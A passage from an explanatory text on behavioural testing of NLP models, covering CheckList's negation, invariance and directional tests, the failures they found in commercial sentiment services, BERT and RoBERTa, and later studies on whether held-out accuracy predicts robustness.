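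Suppose an airline wants to sort tweets about its flights with a model that gives each tweet a probability of being positive. The airline treats a probability from 1/3 to 2/3 as neutral. The model's developer has 500 unlabelled tweets that mention a city, and writes three tests.

The first is an MFT for negation, based on a template from Ribeiro and colleagues, "I {NEGATION} {POS_VERB} the {THING}." The fillers are:

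- NEGATION: didn't, don't, can't say I, don't think I
- POS_VERB: love, like, enjoy, admire, appreciate
- THING: food, flight, service, seat, crew, pilot, cabin, airline, plane, staff

These give 4 × 5 × 10 = 200 sentences, from "I didn't love the food" to "I don't think I appreciate the staff". The developer has to choose the expected label, which here is negative for all of them. Some people might read "I can't say I love the food" as lukewarm, so a more cautious developer could also accept "neutral".

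The INV test replaces the city in each of the 500 tweets with another from the lexicon, and the model fails on a tweet if its predicted sentiment changes. The DIR test adds "You are lame." to the end of each original tweet, and the model fails if the probability it gives to "positive" rises by more than 0.1. The following example results use invented predictions.

| Capability | Type | Cases | Failures | Failure rate |
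|---|---|---|---|---|
| Negation | MFT | 200 | 92 | 46% |
| Named entities | INV | 500 | 35 | 7% |
| Vocabulary | DIR | 500 | 90 | 18% |

A failure rate of 46% on such simple sentences is alarming, but the developer also needs to see where the failures are. Suppose each negation has 50 sentences, and the model fails 2 with "didn't", 3 with "don't", 46 with "can't say I" and 41 with "don't think I". Every negation appears with the same verbs and nouns, so the difference must come from the negations. The model usually passes when "not" is attached to the main verb and usually fails when the negation is in an outer phrase, so the developer now knows what kind of training examples to look for.

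The breakdown also shows how much the 46% failure rate depends on the fillers. It would have been 5% with only "didn't" and "don't" in the template, and 87% with only the other two. Ten more nouns would double the number of cases but reveal little, whereas four more negations might uncover a new problem. In their talk, Ribeiro and colleagues said the exact rate matters less than whether it is "high enough" to count as a failure, which they consider a case-by-case judgement. They would be willing to pass a model that failed only on rare words.

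In the INV test, suppose the label changed for 60 tweets, but for 25 of them the probability moved by 0.1 or less. Excluding those 25 leaves the 35 failures in the table. By Luz de Araujo and Roth's definition, all 60 would count, and the failure rate would be 12%. If changing the city doesn't change the sentiment, at least one prediction in each of the 60 pairs must be wrong. The developer therefore knows, without labelling any tweets, that the model made at least 60 errors in 1,000 predictions, but not which prediction in each pair was wrong. If 21 of the 35 failures involve a change to Newark, the model has probably learned from its training text to associate Newark with a particular sentiment. If the failures are spread over many cities, the model may just be unstable on tweets near the boundary between two labels.

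For the DIR test, it helps to sort the tweets by their original probability of being positive.

| Probability before the insult | Tweets | Failures |
|---|---|---|
| Below 1/3 | 200 | 81 |
| 1/3 to 2/3 | 120 | 8 |
| 2/3 to 0.9 | 80 | 1 |
| Above 0.9 | 100 | 0 |

The 100 tweets in the last row could not have failed, because a probability above 0.9 cannot rise by more than 0.1. Without them, the failure rate is 22.5% instead of 18%. Nearly all the failures are tweets that were already negative and became less so when the developer added an insult. The model may roughly average the sentiment of the sentences, so that "You are lame" dilutes an angry complaint. The developer could check this by adding a neutral sentence, such as "It is Tuesday." If the probability of "positive" rises by a similar amount or more, dilution is the likely cause. If it doesn't rise, the model may have learned to associate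 the words "You are" with compliments.

To compare models, Luz de Araujo and Roth average the pass rates of all functionalities. Here the average is (54 + 93 + 82)/3, or 76.3%. If the developer added two easy tests that the model passed completely, the average would rise to 85.8% with no change to the model. An average is useful for comparing two models on the same suite, but it is a poor measure of how good either one is. Like a held-out score, it also leaves out the separate results that make the suite useful.

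### Scope, and the difference from a challenge set

Ribeiro and colleagues intend CheckList to complement benchmarks and challenge sets, not replace them. They call the ten capabilities a starting point, to which users should add skills specific to their task. For example, a Microsoft team that tried the method added the handling of texts of different lengths to the list.

The CheckList paper lists several problems that the method cannot address directly, including labelling errors, the biases of the people who wrote or labelled the data, confusion between versions of a dataset, and the difficulty of explaining a model's decisions. These problems all concern the data or the inside of the model, but a black-box tester sees only the outputs. If wrong labels in the training data have taught a model to misread "can't say I", the negation test will reveal the misreading but not its cause.

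The paper also lists worst-case security among the problems CheckList does not address, for a different reason. An attacker looks for any input that makes the model misbehave, and may try millions of strange ones. A suite of a few hundred ordinary sentences is about as unlikely to include that input as a random test of the quadratic program is to include a = 0.

Behavioural test suites overlap with challenge sets. Luz de Araujo and Roth write that suites can be seen as controlled challenge datasets, and HANS could be added to CheckList as 30 MFTs, since each of its 30 templates has a fixed label. But Ribeiro and colleagues point to practical differences. Most challenge sets are for natural language inference, while CheckList is a method for any task. Challenge sets are often small and unlike real text, whereas INV and DIR tests can use as much real text as the tester has. Many challenge sets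 also concentrate on extreme or difficult cases, while MFTs include cases that should be easy for any model with the skill being tested, so failures on those cases can't be excused by saying that people would struggle with them too.

HANS and CheckList also have different starting points. McCoy and colleagues started from suspected shortcuts, so they included sentences on which each shortcut works as well as sentences on which it fails. A CheckList user starts from what the task requires and can find failures that nobody had guessed at, but a high failure rate alone does not show which rule the model is following. The tester has to add the comparison that is built into HANS. For example, a model that called every sentence negative would pass all 200 cases of the airline's negation test, but it would fail all 50 sentences of the form "I {POS_VERB} the {THING}" if the tester added them with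 "positive" as the expected label.

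## What CheckList found in commercial and research models

In November 2019, Ribeiro and colleagues ran CheckList on three paid sentiment services: Microsoft's Text Analytics, Google Cloud's Natural Language and Amazon's Comprehend. They ran the same tests on BERT and RoBERTa, each fine-tuned on SST-2's film reviews, and wrote further suites for detecting duplicate questions and for reading comprehension. Their paper won best overall paper at ACL 2020, a leading language technology conference. Newer models have since replaced those it tested, but Gupta, Rajendhran and colleagues (2023) still found significant gaps on CheckList tests in a study of over 20 models, *Whispers of Doubt Amidst Echoes of Triumph in NLP Robustness*.

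### Sentiment about airlines

All three companies listed social media as a use for their services, so Ribeiro and colleagues tested the services on tweets to airlines and on invented sentences about flights. The table gives failure rates in per cent for nine of the paper's 17 sentiment tests.

| Test case | Expected | Microsoft | Google | Amazon | BERT | RoBERTa |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "That cabin crew is extraordinary." | positive | 4.0 | 15.0 | 2.8 | 0.0 | 0.2 |
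| "That is a private aircraft." | neutral | 0.0 | 7.6 | 4.8 | 94.6 | 81.8 |
| A real tweet with its place name changed | same label | 7.0 | 20.8 | 14.8 | 7.6 | 6.4 |
| A real tweet with an insult added | not more positive | 0.8 | 34.6 | 5.0 | 0.0 | 13.2 |
| "I used to hate this airline, although now I like it." | positive | 41.0 | 36.6 | 42.2 | 18.8 | 11.0 |
| "The food is not poor." | positive or neutral | 18.8 | 54.2 | 29.4 | 13.2 | 2.6 |
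| "I thought the plane would be awful, but it wasn't." | positive or neutral | 100.0 | 90.4 | 100.0 | 84.8 | 7.2 |
| "I wouldn't say, given it's a Tuesday, that this pilot was great." | negative | 98.4 | 100.0 | 100.0 | 74.0 | 30.2 |
| "Do I think the pilot was fantastic? No." | negative | 96.8 | 90.8 | 81.6 | 55.4 | 54.8 |

The services mostly handled plain opinions correctly but failed almost completely when the negation came at the end of the sentence or far from the word it applied to. Ribeiro and colleagues retested the services in April 2020 and got similar results, so a temporary fault is unlikely to explain the failures.

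The tests on real tweets are better evidence about ordinary use, because only the change is artificial. Replacing a place name changed the label from Google's service for about one tweet in five. Amazon's service was most sensitive to random links and usernames, which are even less relevant than place names and are common on Twitter. When Ribeiro and colleagues added one, Amazon's label changed for 24.8% of tweets.

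Apart from tests that required the answer "neutral", BERT and RoBERTa beat all three services on almost every test. Ribeiro and colleagues found this surprising because the companies regularly improved their services with customer feedback, while the research models had learned sentiment only from film reviews.

The services passed a simple fairness test by labelling sentences such as "I am a black woman" neutral every time. BERT labelled such sentences negative whenever the identity term was "black", "atheist", "gay" or "lesbian", and positive when it was "Asian" or "straight". BERT had no neutral label, so it had to choose positive or negative, but that does not explain why its choice differed between groups. Ribeiro and colleagues warned that the services' success showed only that they were "not unfair enough to fail these simple tests". The warning proved justified when Ribeiro and Lundberg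 (2022), in *Adaptive Testing and Debugging of NLP Models*, found that Microsoft's service labelled "I am a racial minority" negative.

### Negation in the benchmark and in the tests

About 18% of the sentences in SST-2's validation set contain a negation. BERT classified 91.5% of those sentences correctly and RoBERTa 93.9%, nearly as high as their accuracy on the whole set. A developer who broke the held-out score down by negation would have concluded that both models handled it well. Yet on test sentences like "I thought the plane would be awful, but it wasn't", BERT failed 84.8% of the time and RoBERTa 7.2%, a gap of about 78 points, compared with 2.4 points on the benchmark's negated sentences.

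Many negations in film reviews don't affect the label. Hossain, Chinnappa and Blanco (2022), in *An Analysis of Negation in Natural Language Understanding Corpora*, examined 263 SST-2 validation sentences with a negation, counting words like "unpleasant" as well as "not". In 63% of them, removing the negation would not change the correct label. For example, one reviewer writes that even if you don't think Kissinger guiltier than most statesmen, his trial would be great fun to watch. The review is positive with or without the "n't". RoBERTa's F1 was 0.95 on the sentences where the negation didn't matter and 0.86 on those where it did.

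BERT seems to have had trouble with particular forms of negation rather than ignoring negation altogether. Suppose the same 63% applies to the sentences that Ribeiro and colleagues counted. Even if BERT got all of that 63% right, it must have got about 77% of the rest right to reach 91.5% overall. It also failed only 13.2% of the sentences like "The food is not poor", in which "not" stands next to the word it reverses. The forms that BERT found difficult must be rare in the benchmark. If it failed 80% of them in film reviews too, they could make up at most about a tenth of the negated sentences, or 2% of the validation set. The held-out score hid the problem because failures on such a small group have little effect on an overall score.

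The missing neutral label almost certainly explains some of the other failures, including BERT's failure on 94.6% of the neutral statements and 98.4% of negated ones such as "This aircraft is not private." Without a neutral label, each model could pass only if its probability of "positive" fell in CheckList's middle band of 1/3 to 2/3. These results are very weak evidence of whether the models understood the sentences.

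CheckList treated a research model's answer as "neutral" when its probability for "positive" was between one third and two thirds. This rule does little to explain BERT's failures on the sentence about the plane that wasn't awful. "Positive" and "neutral" were both acceptable there, so BERT failed only when it gave "negative" a probability of at least two thirds. But the rule counted against the research models on the sentence about Tuesday, where the expected answer was "negative". An ordinary two-label test would have accepted a probability of 0.4 for "positive", but CheckList treated it as "neutral" and therefore wrong. Some readers might also take "I wouldn't say that this pilot was great" as lukewarm. BERT's 74.0% failure rate is therefore probably too high, and anyone can work out by how much from the stored predictions of all five models, which Ribeiro and colleagues published.

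The change of subject from films to flights does not explain much either. BERT passed every test case that stated a plain opinion about aircraft or cabin crew, so it could apply what it had learned to short sentences about airlines. Training with a neutral label did not fix the failures in general. Ribeiro and Lundberg fine-tuned a larger version of RoBERTa on film reviews with three labels, and it still failed more than 20% of the cases in 11 of the sentiment suite's 39 topics. That count covers all capabilities, so it does not show whether a neutral label helps with negation.

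### Duplicate questions and reading comprehension

BERT and RoBERTa scored 91.1% and 91.3% on Quora Question Pairs, above the human estimate. But both models wrongly classified about 78% of question pairs as duplicates when one question had an extra word that changed its meaning, as in "Is Mark Wright a photographer?" and "Is Mark Wright an accredited photographer?" BERT made the same error on 98.0% of pairs that swapped "before" for "after", such as questions about eating before and after 10pm, compared with 34.4% for RoBERTa.

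Two of the tests together seem to reveal a shortcut. RoBERTa failed 98.6% of duplicate pairs like "Does Anna love Benjamin?" and "Is Benjamin loved by Anna?", and every non-duplicate pair like "Does Danielle support Alyssa?" and "Is Danielle supported by Alyssa?". A model that always gave the same answer would have passed one of these tests. RoBERTa's answers fit a rule that two questions are duplicates if the names come in the same order.

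A third test contradicts this as a general rule. RoBERTa called "Is Sean hurting Ethan?" and "Is Ethan hurting Sean?" duplicates every time, although the names are in opposite orders. The model clearly was not keeping track of who did what to whom, but its rule must be more complicated. Ribeiro and colleagues write that the models were "likely relying on shortcuts", and the failure rates don't support a much stronger conclusion.

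CheckList's reading comprehension tests used the larger BERT, which had scored 93.2 on SQuAD. Given "Jacob is shorter than Kimberly" and asked who is taller, the model failed 67.3% of the time. It failed 60.8% of questions that required telling subject from object, such as "Who is bothered?" after "Richard bothers Elizabeth."

The model also relied on stereotypes about jobs. Ribeiro and colleagues wrote passages such as "John is not a doctor, Mary is" and asked who the doctor was. When the doctor was a woman, the model wrongly named the man 89.1% of the time. When the doctor was a man, it wrongly named the woman 3.2% of the time. The model therefore named the man in at least 89% of cases, whichever person the passage described as a doctor. Averaging the two error rates would hide this bias, because the result, 46%, would look like guessing.

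When "secretary" replaced "doctor", the bias reversed. The model wrongly named the woman 60.5% of the time and the man 4.0%. Ribeiro and colleagues' conference talk gives slightly different figures (93.3% and 1.2% for doctors) with the same pattern.

In the talk, they conceded that some of these failures were unsurprising, because SQuAD has no passages as short as the ones in their tests. But they argued that this is a fault of the dataset, since people outside the benchmark do write short passages. Their argument is fair if the tests are meant to show whether the model can read, but less convincing if they are meant to predict how it would do on encyclopedia articles.

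### How the choice of tests affects the rates

Ribeiro and colleagues say they chose the sentiment tests in the paper for their high failure rates. The paper's tables have 17 rows for sentiment and 23 for duplicate questions, while Ribeiro and Lundberg count 39 and 53 topics in the released suites. An average over the published rows would therefore make the models look worse than an average over the whole suite. The selection does not weaken the claim that the failures exist, because a single row is enough to show that a commercial service misreads a simple kind of sentence.

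The exact percentages also depend on how the test sentences are worded. The paper reports that Google's service failed on 76.4% of sentences that negate something positive, such as "I can't say I love the food." In the talk, the failure rate is 49.2% for a set of negated positives that the slides label "easy", which includes "The cabin crew was not great." With 500 cases per test, the error due to chance is typically about two points, so the choice of sentences matters far more than their number.

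Nobody measured how often customers send such sentences, either. If one tweet in 500 had its negation at the end, a service that misclassified all of them would make two extra mistakes in every 1,000 tweets, and a company might reasonably leave the fault for later. If complaints often took the form "I hoped the crew would help, but they didn't", the same fault would be urgent, even though the failure rate on the test would be the same.

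Low failure rates also depended on the choice of tests. Ribeiro and Lundberg built AdaTest, a tool that uses a large language model to suggest new test sentences and lists likely failures first, so that a person can keep the valid ones. In their study, ten people with a background in machine learning looked for failures in Microsoft's sentiment service and a text-completion model, using AdaTest for some eight-minute tasks and CheckList for others. They found about five times as many failures per minute with AdaTest.

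Some of those failures were in areas where the 2020 tests had found almost nothing wrong. Microsoft's service had failed 4% of the cases in a test that included clearly positive sentences, and none in a test of negated positives. The participants found that it called "Everything was freaking sensational" negative and "I didn't think the food was that good" positive. It labelled "I really liked this place" correctly but called "I really like this place" neutral, an error that a template with only past-tense verbs would have missed. Counting failures per minute favours a tool that searches for them, so the fivefold gain does not measure how bad the service was, but these are simple sentences to get wrong.

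### Five hours with Microsoft's team

Ribeiro and colleagues also wanted to know whether CheckList would help people who already tested their models thoroughly. They invited the team behind Microsoft's sentiment service to a session of about five hours. The team already used public benchmarks and others it had built for negation and emojis. When customers reported errors, the team fixed them and added the examples to its tests.

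Ribeiro and colleagues explained the method to the team without revealing the tests they had already written. The team came up with about 30 tests covering all the capabilities, roughly half of them MFTs, and had time to implement about 20 with coding help from Ribeiro and colleagues. Many resembled the tests in the paper, but some were new. The team tested hashtags such as "#IHateYou", hidden negations such as "I wish it was good", and complaints that depend on what a customer expects, such as a hotel room having no air conditioning.

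The team found many bugs it had not known about and planned to fix them in the next version. It said CheckList tested skills much more thoroughly, even those the team already had a benchmark for, such as negation. The team also said it would make the method part of its development routine.

The session is good evidence that a carefully tested product can still have basic faults and that its own developers can find them in an afternoon. It is weak evidence that they found them because of CheckList, since there was no comparison session in which the same people spent five hours looking for bugs in their usual way, and the paper gives no count of the bugs. CheckList's inventors also taught the method and helped with the programming, and the lead inventor worked for the same company as the team. Another team working from the instructions alone might have benefited less.

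### An experiment with 18 practitioners

A second study did have a comparison group. Ribeiro and colleagues recruited 18 people with at least a graduate course in language processing or equivalent experience, and gave them two hours, including instructions, to test BERT on duplicate questions. Only one had worked with this dataset before. All participants could look at the validation data. Because time was short, Ribeiro and colleagues limited the study to MFTs.

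Each of the three groups had six people. One group had no further guidance, another had short descriptions of CheckList's capabilities, and the third had both the descriptions and the tools for filling templates. The table gives each group's average and spread.

| | No guidance | Capabilities | Capabilities and templates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tests written | 5.8 ± 1.1 | 10.2 ± 1.8 | 13.5 ± 3.4 |
| Cases per test | 7.3 ± 5.6 | 5.0 ± 1.2 | 198.0 ± 96 |
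| Capabilities tested | 3.2 ± 0.7 | 7.5 ± 1.9 | 7.8 ± 1.1 |
| Bugs of severity 3 or more | 2.2 ± 1.2 | 5.5 ± 1.7 | 6.2 ± 0.9 |

Participants rated the severity of their own findings from 1 (not a bug) to 5 (no model with this bug should be in production), with 3 meaning that the bug was worth investigating and fixing. People with the full set of tools found nearly three times as many bugs rated 3 or higher as people without guidance.

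The list of capabilities raised the average from 2.2 bugs to 5.5, and the templates added only another 0.7. If the spreads are standard deviations, the increase of 3.3 is nearly four times its standard error, which is hard to attribute to chance even with groups of six. The further 0.7 is less than one standard error, so the experiment does not show that templates help people find more bugs. The templates did make each test much larger. Ribeiro and colleagues observed that people without templates often tested the right idea, such as negation, but missed the bug because they tried too few examples.

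The unaided group tested vocabulary, synonyms, typos and a little of who did what to whom, but did not test negation, time or pronouns. A short list of what language involves was enough to lead people to areas where BERT was weak.

Self-ratings are a weakness, since people who have just learned a method may be keener to call their findings serious. Ribeiro and colleagues therefore asked someone who had written no tests to rate the bugs again, and the totals were nearly identical. One extra rater is a modest check, but it makes inflated ratings an unlikely explanation for a nearly threefold difference. It is unclear how far the result extends, because the study covered one model and one task for two hours. A team that spent weeks on a product might eventually think of the missing capabilities without a list.

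### An offensive-content detector

In *A Case Study of Efficacy and Challenges in Practical Human-in-Loop Evaluation*, Bhatt, Jain and colleagues (2021) tried CheckList on another Microsoft system, an in-house detector of offensive content. Its developers had fine-tuned a large multilingual model on 481,000 examples. On a test set of 10,000 texts distributed much like the training data, the detector scored an F1 of 79.9 and caught 80.1% of the offensive texts.

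An annotator wrote templates for the kinds of content the detector was supposed to catch, from insults to requests for illegal drugs. The detector missed 47.4% of the simple insults to individuals but only 22.8% of those to groups, perhaps because the templates contained names it had not seen in training. It missed between 32% and 46% of offensive sentences with a negation, such as "Policemen cannot be good." Swapping two neighbouring letters in a sentence led to a failure rate of 46.6%, and doing so twice raised it to 59.1%. The detector did best on unsafe requests, with a failure rate of 6%.

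Such failure rates, which Bhatt and colleagues call huge, are less dramatic when compared with the detector's usual miss rate. The templates produced only offensive sentences, so every failure was an offensive text that the detector had missed, and it already missed 19.9% of the offensive texts in the ordinary test set. Four more annotators then wrote their own templates from the same guidelines, and the detector's average failure rate on the five sets ranged from 20.1% to 38.0%. A team with only one annotator could therefore have found the templates about as hard for the detector as the ordinary test set, or found that they nearly doubled its miss rate.

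Bhatt and colleagues next used the templates to repair the detector. They added 60% of the first annotator's examples to the training data, retrained the model, and tested it on the remaining 40% and on everything the other four annotators had written. The table gives the average failure rates in per cent.

| Templates by | Original detector | Retrained on annotator 1's templates |
|---|---|---|
| Annotator 1 (the other 40%) | 38.0 | 4.0 |
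| Annotator 2 | 20.1 | 12.7 |
| Annotator 3 | 28.2 | 5.7 |
| Annotator 4 | 26.4 | 18.8 |
| Annotator 5 | 34.1 | 13.7 |

The drop from 38.0% to 4.0% is the least informative figure in the table. The training and test sentences came from the same templates, so this was another i.i.d. split, and a model could do well by learning the templates. The other four rows are much better evidence because no two annotators had written an identical template. The retrained detector improved on all four, though by as little as 7.4 points. When Bhatt and colleagues repeated the procedure with each annotator's templates in turn, every retrained model improved on every other annotator's set, by 0.2 to 22.6 points.

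The F1 on the ordinary test set stayed between 79.7 and 80.4 for all five retrained models. Bhatt and colleagues take this as a sign that the benchmark contained too few of the relevant sentences to show the improvement. The stable F1 also suggests that the retrained models had not simply become more likely to flag any text, which would have lowered their precision. But the annotators wrote no harmless sentences to match the offensive ones, so a detector that flagged every text would have passed all their tests. The study therefore doesn't show whether a detector that had learned to catch "Policemen cannot be good" would also flag "Policemen can be good."

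Annotators wrote templates slowly, at five to seven an hour, and took between half a day and two days to finish a set of 18 to 25. Although they all knew language processing well, they said that starting from nothing was difficult and that they could not tell which templates were good without seeing the model's answers.

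## Retests: later models and later suites

Most of the failures described so far come from models built between 2017 and 2020. In 2023, Gupta and colleagues checked which of these failures still occurred in better models. They recorded which datasets researchers had used to train models and which to test their robustness in 177 conference papers from 2020 to 2022. After dropping the less common training datasets, they had 101 pairs of training and test data. They fine-tuned 19 models with between 60 million and 13 billion parameters (the numbers a network adjusts as it learns) and averaged the results over three random seeds.

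### What had changed by 2023

On 14 of the 101 pairs, at least one of the 19 models scored over 90% on the ordinary test set and lost no more than three points on the out-of-distribution one. This standard is lenient, since only one model had to meet it, but it does show that these shifts no longer make every model fail. For example, models trained on MNLI did well on SNLI, where the strongest model from MNLI's makers had scored 60.7% in 2017, though they still did badly on a third inference dataset, DNLI. Gupta and colleagues advise researchers to stop using the 14 pairs to study robustness.

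Challenge sets gave more mixed results. The table shows the best score on each test among models that scored at least 85 on their ordinary test set. The best model may differ from row to row.

| Challenge set | What makes it hard | Best score | Compared with ordinary test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breaking NLI | Simple inferences about single words | 97.9 | 6.7 higher |
| HANS, lexical overlap | Same words, different meaning | 98.9 | 6.8 higher |
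| HANS, constituent | A clause that need not be true | 71.2 | 21.1 lower |
| HANS, subsequence | A misleading run of words | 70.3 | 21.9 lower |
| AddOneSent | A distracting sentence added to a passage | 85.0 | 8.8 lower |
| PAWS-QQP | Question pairs that share most of their words | 50.9 | 42.2 lower |
| ANLI, round 3 | Hypotheses written to fool strong models | 49.6 | 42.5 lower |

On AddOneSent, the version of Jia and Liang's test that adds a distractor at random, the best later model had closed most of the gap between the 2017 models' average of 46.6 and the human score of 89.2. Sentiment classifiers no longer failed on any of their challenge sets. On HANS, at least one model had clearly stopped relying on word overlap, but the other two heuristics were still a problem. Each heuristic gives the right answer on half of its pairs, so a model that always followed it would score 50%. A model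 that scored about 70% by getting every pair right where the heuristic works would have got only about 40% of the exceptions right.

The original BERT still fails when retrained. Ravuru and Srivastava fine-tuned three copies on MNLI in 2026, and their average accuracy on the HANS exceptions was 9.5% for lexical overlap, 1.4% for subsequence and 5.3% for constituent. The best of the training methods they tried for reducing reliance on known cues raised these figures to 55%, 19% and 35%. The improvement since 2019 therefore comes more from better models and data than from a remedy that works on any model.

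A recent release date does not guarantee a good score on HANS either. *Fine-Grained Analysis of Shared Syntactic Mechanisms in Language Models* (2026) reports that Gemma 3 1B, a small Google model, scored 52.3%. BERT's overall score in Ravuru and Srivastava's experiment was 52.4%, but the two models may make different mistakes. BERT scores near 50% because it follows the heuristics, while another model could get the same score by answering at random.

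Better training data may help more. Gupta and colleagues trained an 11-billion-parameter T5 on WANLI, a newer inference dataset, and the model did not break on any part of HANS. But they counted a break as a drop from the model's score on WANLI's own test set, which was only 78.3%, so it could pass with lower HANS scores than a model with a higher starting score.

### CheckList and contrast sets again

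The gap on CheckList's duplicate-question tests had narrowed but not closed. All 19 models scored above 89% on Quora Question Pairs, but their average accuracy on the CheckList tests was much lower, with the weakest model at 51%. Each model exceeded 95% accuracy on fewer than 45% of the 53 tests, although Ribeiro and colleagues had meant most of them to be easy. On seven tests, which covered five capabilities, no model scored above 60%.

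Larger models generally did better, but the gains levelled off well short of a full pass. On several tests, accuracy fell by ten points from one model size to the next. Two newer models with 13 billion parameters, including Llama 2, did no better than the 11-billion-parameter T5. Gupta and colleagues conclude that scaling helps, but they see little sign that it will eliminate the failures. They tested no model above 13 billion parameters, so their findings may not hold for much larger ones.

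They also returned to contrast sets, in which a model has to answer both an original example and its edited versions correctly. They gave Flan-T5, a version of T5 trained to follow instructions, eight worked examples per task. Its consistency was well above the 2020 results on four datasets, but still low outside film reviews. Asking the model to reason step by step did not improve consistency on any dataset.

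Some of the old tests were faulty. In an adversarial attack, a program edits a text until the model changes its answer, on the assumption that the edits leave the correct answer unchanged. Gupta and colleagues used GPT-4 to check this assumption on MNLI examples and found that three of five common attack programs had changed the correct answer about 40% of the time. In those cases, the model may have been right to change its answer. GPT-4 also made mistakes on an estimated 10–20% of the examples, too few to explain the result.

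They then counted only attacks that left the correct label unchanged and got past a filter trained to spot edited text. By this measure, the success rate of one attack on GPT-2 XL fell from 94.9% to 6%. That figure overstates how well the defence works, because the filter was trained on output from the same attack program. The problem with the labels also affects CheckList's invariance tests, which assume that an edit doesn't change the right answer. If it does, failing the test means little.

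### When a held-out score predicts performance elsewhere

If better models do better on most tests, perhaps developers can just keep raising the held-out score. The best evidence for this comes from image recognition. In *Accuracy on the Line*, Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021) trained more than 3,000 models, from simple statistical classifiers to large neural networks. They compared each model's held-out accuracy with its accuracy on a second distribution, such as photographs that other researchers had collected for the same categories.

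Models usually did worse on the second distribution, but by a predictable amount. The results fell close to a line

Φ⁻¹(accuracy elsewhere) = a + b × Φ⁻¹(held-out accuracy),

where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the normal distribution's cumulative function. This transformation stretches the scale near 0% and 100%, where a one-point gain is harder to achieve. Suppose a = −0.5 and b = 1. A model with a held-out accuracy of 90% would then score about 78% elsewhere, and one with 97% would score about 92%.

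For 1,060 models trained on CIFAR-10, a dataset of small photographs, the line accounted for 99.5% of the variation in accuracy on a newly collected test set. Changing a model's size, training time or amount of training data moved it along the line but not off it. In *Exploring The Landscape of Distributional Robustness for Question Answering Models*, Awadalla, Wortsman and colleagues (2022) found a similar pattern among over 350 models tested on 16 question-answering datasets. In many cases, held-out performance alone determined performance on other datasets. Training methods meant to improve robustness made no significant difference. Models given a few examples in the prompt, or none, were more robust than fully fine-tuned ones.

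Miller and colleagues themselves reported exceptions. Among models that detect tumours in tissue images, those with 95% held-out accuracy scored between about 50% and 95% on images from a new hospital. The hundred copies of BERT that scored alike on MNLI but very differently on HANS are a similar case.

Models with higher held-out accuracy can do worse on data from a new source. In *ID and OOD Performance Are Sometimes Inversely Correlated on Real-world Datasets*, Teney, Oh and colleagues (2022) returned to the tumour images. They took ten trained networks and repeatedly retrained only the last layer of each, for different lengths of time. For almost every network, the versions with higher held-out accuracy tended to do worse on the new hospital's images, though the differences in held-out accuracy were small. The pattern was clearer with a method that forces models to rely on different features.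 Accuracy on the new hospital's images then rose with held-out accuracy at first, but fell as held-out accuracy increased further.

When Teney and colleagues pooled all ten networks and kept only the versions trained longest, the inverse pattern disappeared. They argue that earlier studies missed it because they sampled models this way. They found inverse patterns to some extent on four of five further datasets, and in published results for three language inference benchmarks. Where such a pattern holds, a developer who chose the model with the highest held-out score would reject the most robust models.

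Whether the trend is positive depends largely on what changes between the two distributions. In the earlier example with 1,000 items, the cue-only model scored 95% and the model that used the intended rule scored 94%. The cue-only model would stay ahead on new data if the cue was right more than 94% of the time, and fall behind if it was right less often. In *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?*, Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues (2025) argue that in many popular out-of-distribution benchmarks the new data look different but the harmful correlations hardly change, so models that rely on them lose little accuracy.

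A positive trend across a whole test set can also hide a negative one in part of it. In *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*, Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025) searched standard out-of-distribution test sets for subsets on which models with higher held-out accuracy did worse. Some of these subsets made up more than half of the test set. Such a search will always turn up a few examples that fit the pattern by chance, but chance is a less likely explanation for subsets this large whose examples, according to the study, have related content.

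Mislabelled training data can also reverse the trend. In *Accuracy on the wrong line* (2024), models learned to recognise digits whose colour was slightly correlated with the label. Models with higher held-out accuracy also did better when the colour cue was weaker if few training labels were wrong, but did worse if many were. In a similar experiment with satellite images, the trend stayed positive if training stopped before the models had memorised the wrong labels.

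Elangovan, He and colleagues (2024), in *Principles from Clinical Research for NLP Model Generalization*, object that researchers often explain poor results on new text by calling it out-of-distribution, a description that fits almost any text. They studied a model that searches biomedical abstracts for statements that one protein modifies another. On its test set, 62.5% of the modifications it reported were correct, but when experts checked 30 of its confident reports from new abstracts, they found only six correct.

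A simple classifier based on common words and measures such as the distance between the protein names predicted the model's answers better than the correct ones. It scored 0.73 against the model's answers and 0.55 against the correct labels, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance. This suggests that the model had learned the surface pattern during training and would have been unreliable anyway. But the new abstracts may also have contained fewer real cases, which would lower the share of correct reports even for a sound model.

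In *When Benchmarks Lie* (2026), a classifier for malicious prompts scored 8.4 points lower on datasets left out of its training. None of seven standard remedies narrowed the gap much.

### Putting unlikely sentences in the test set

A developer without new data can still make a split harder. Godbole and Jia (2022), in *Benchmarking Long-tail Generalization with Likelihood Splits*, put ordinary sentences in the training set and unusual ones in the test set. They used GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, to decide which were which. It gives each word a probability based on the words before it, and the score of a text x is the sum of the logarithms:

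s(x) = Σ log P(wordᵢ | the words before it).

The examples with the lowest scores become the test set. For SNLI, Godbole and Jia scored only the hypothesis, given the premise and the label, so an example counted as unusual if its hypothesis was unexpected for that premise. They also kept the three labels balanced. In the main version, they first fine-tuned GPT-2 on the dataset, then used it to score only examples it had not been trained on.

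Compared with a random split, error rates rose in relative terms by 33% on BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions about passages, by 59% on a task of turning questions into database queries, and by 93% on SNLI. On BoolQ, the accuracy of the larger RoBERTa fell from 84.4% to 79.3%, so its error rate rose from 15.6% to 20.7%. On SNLI, its accuracy fell from 90.5% to 82.4%.

Longer texts have lower likelihood scores because every extra word adds a negative number. The method could therefore have been selecting long sentences. Godbole and Jia checked this by choosing the least likely examples within each length. On the database task, T5's accuracy was 78.6% on a random split, 66.0% on the original likelihood split and 71.3% with length controlled, so length explained part of the drop. On SNLI, controlling for length made the test slightly harder.

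The method also avoids Bowman and Dahl's main objection to adversarial filtering, that it penalises whichever model did the filtering. On the database task, T5 beat GPT-2 by 9.3 points on the random split and by 8.8 on the likelihood split, so GPT-2 was not at a special disadvantage. But an unusual sentence can still fit a cue. If an unlikely hypothesis contains "not" and is a contradiction, a model that treats "not" as a sign of contradiction will still label it correctly.

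### Harmless look-alikes and clusters of failures

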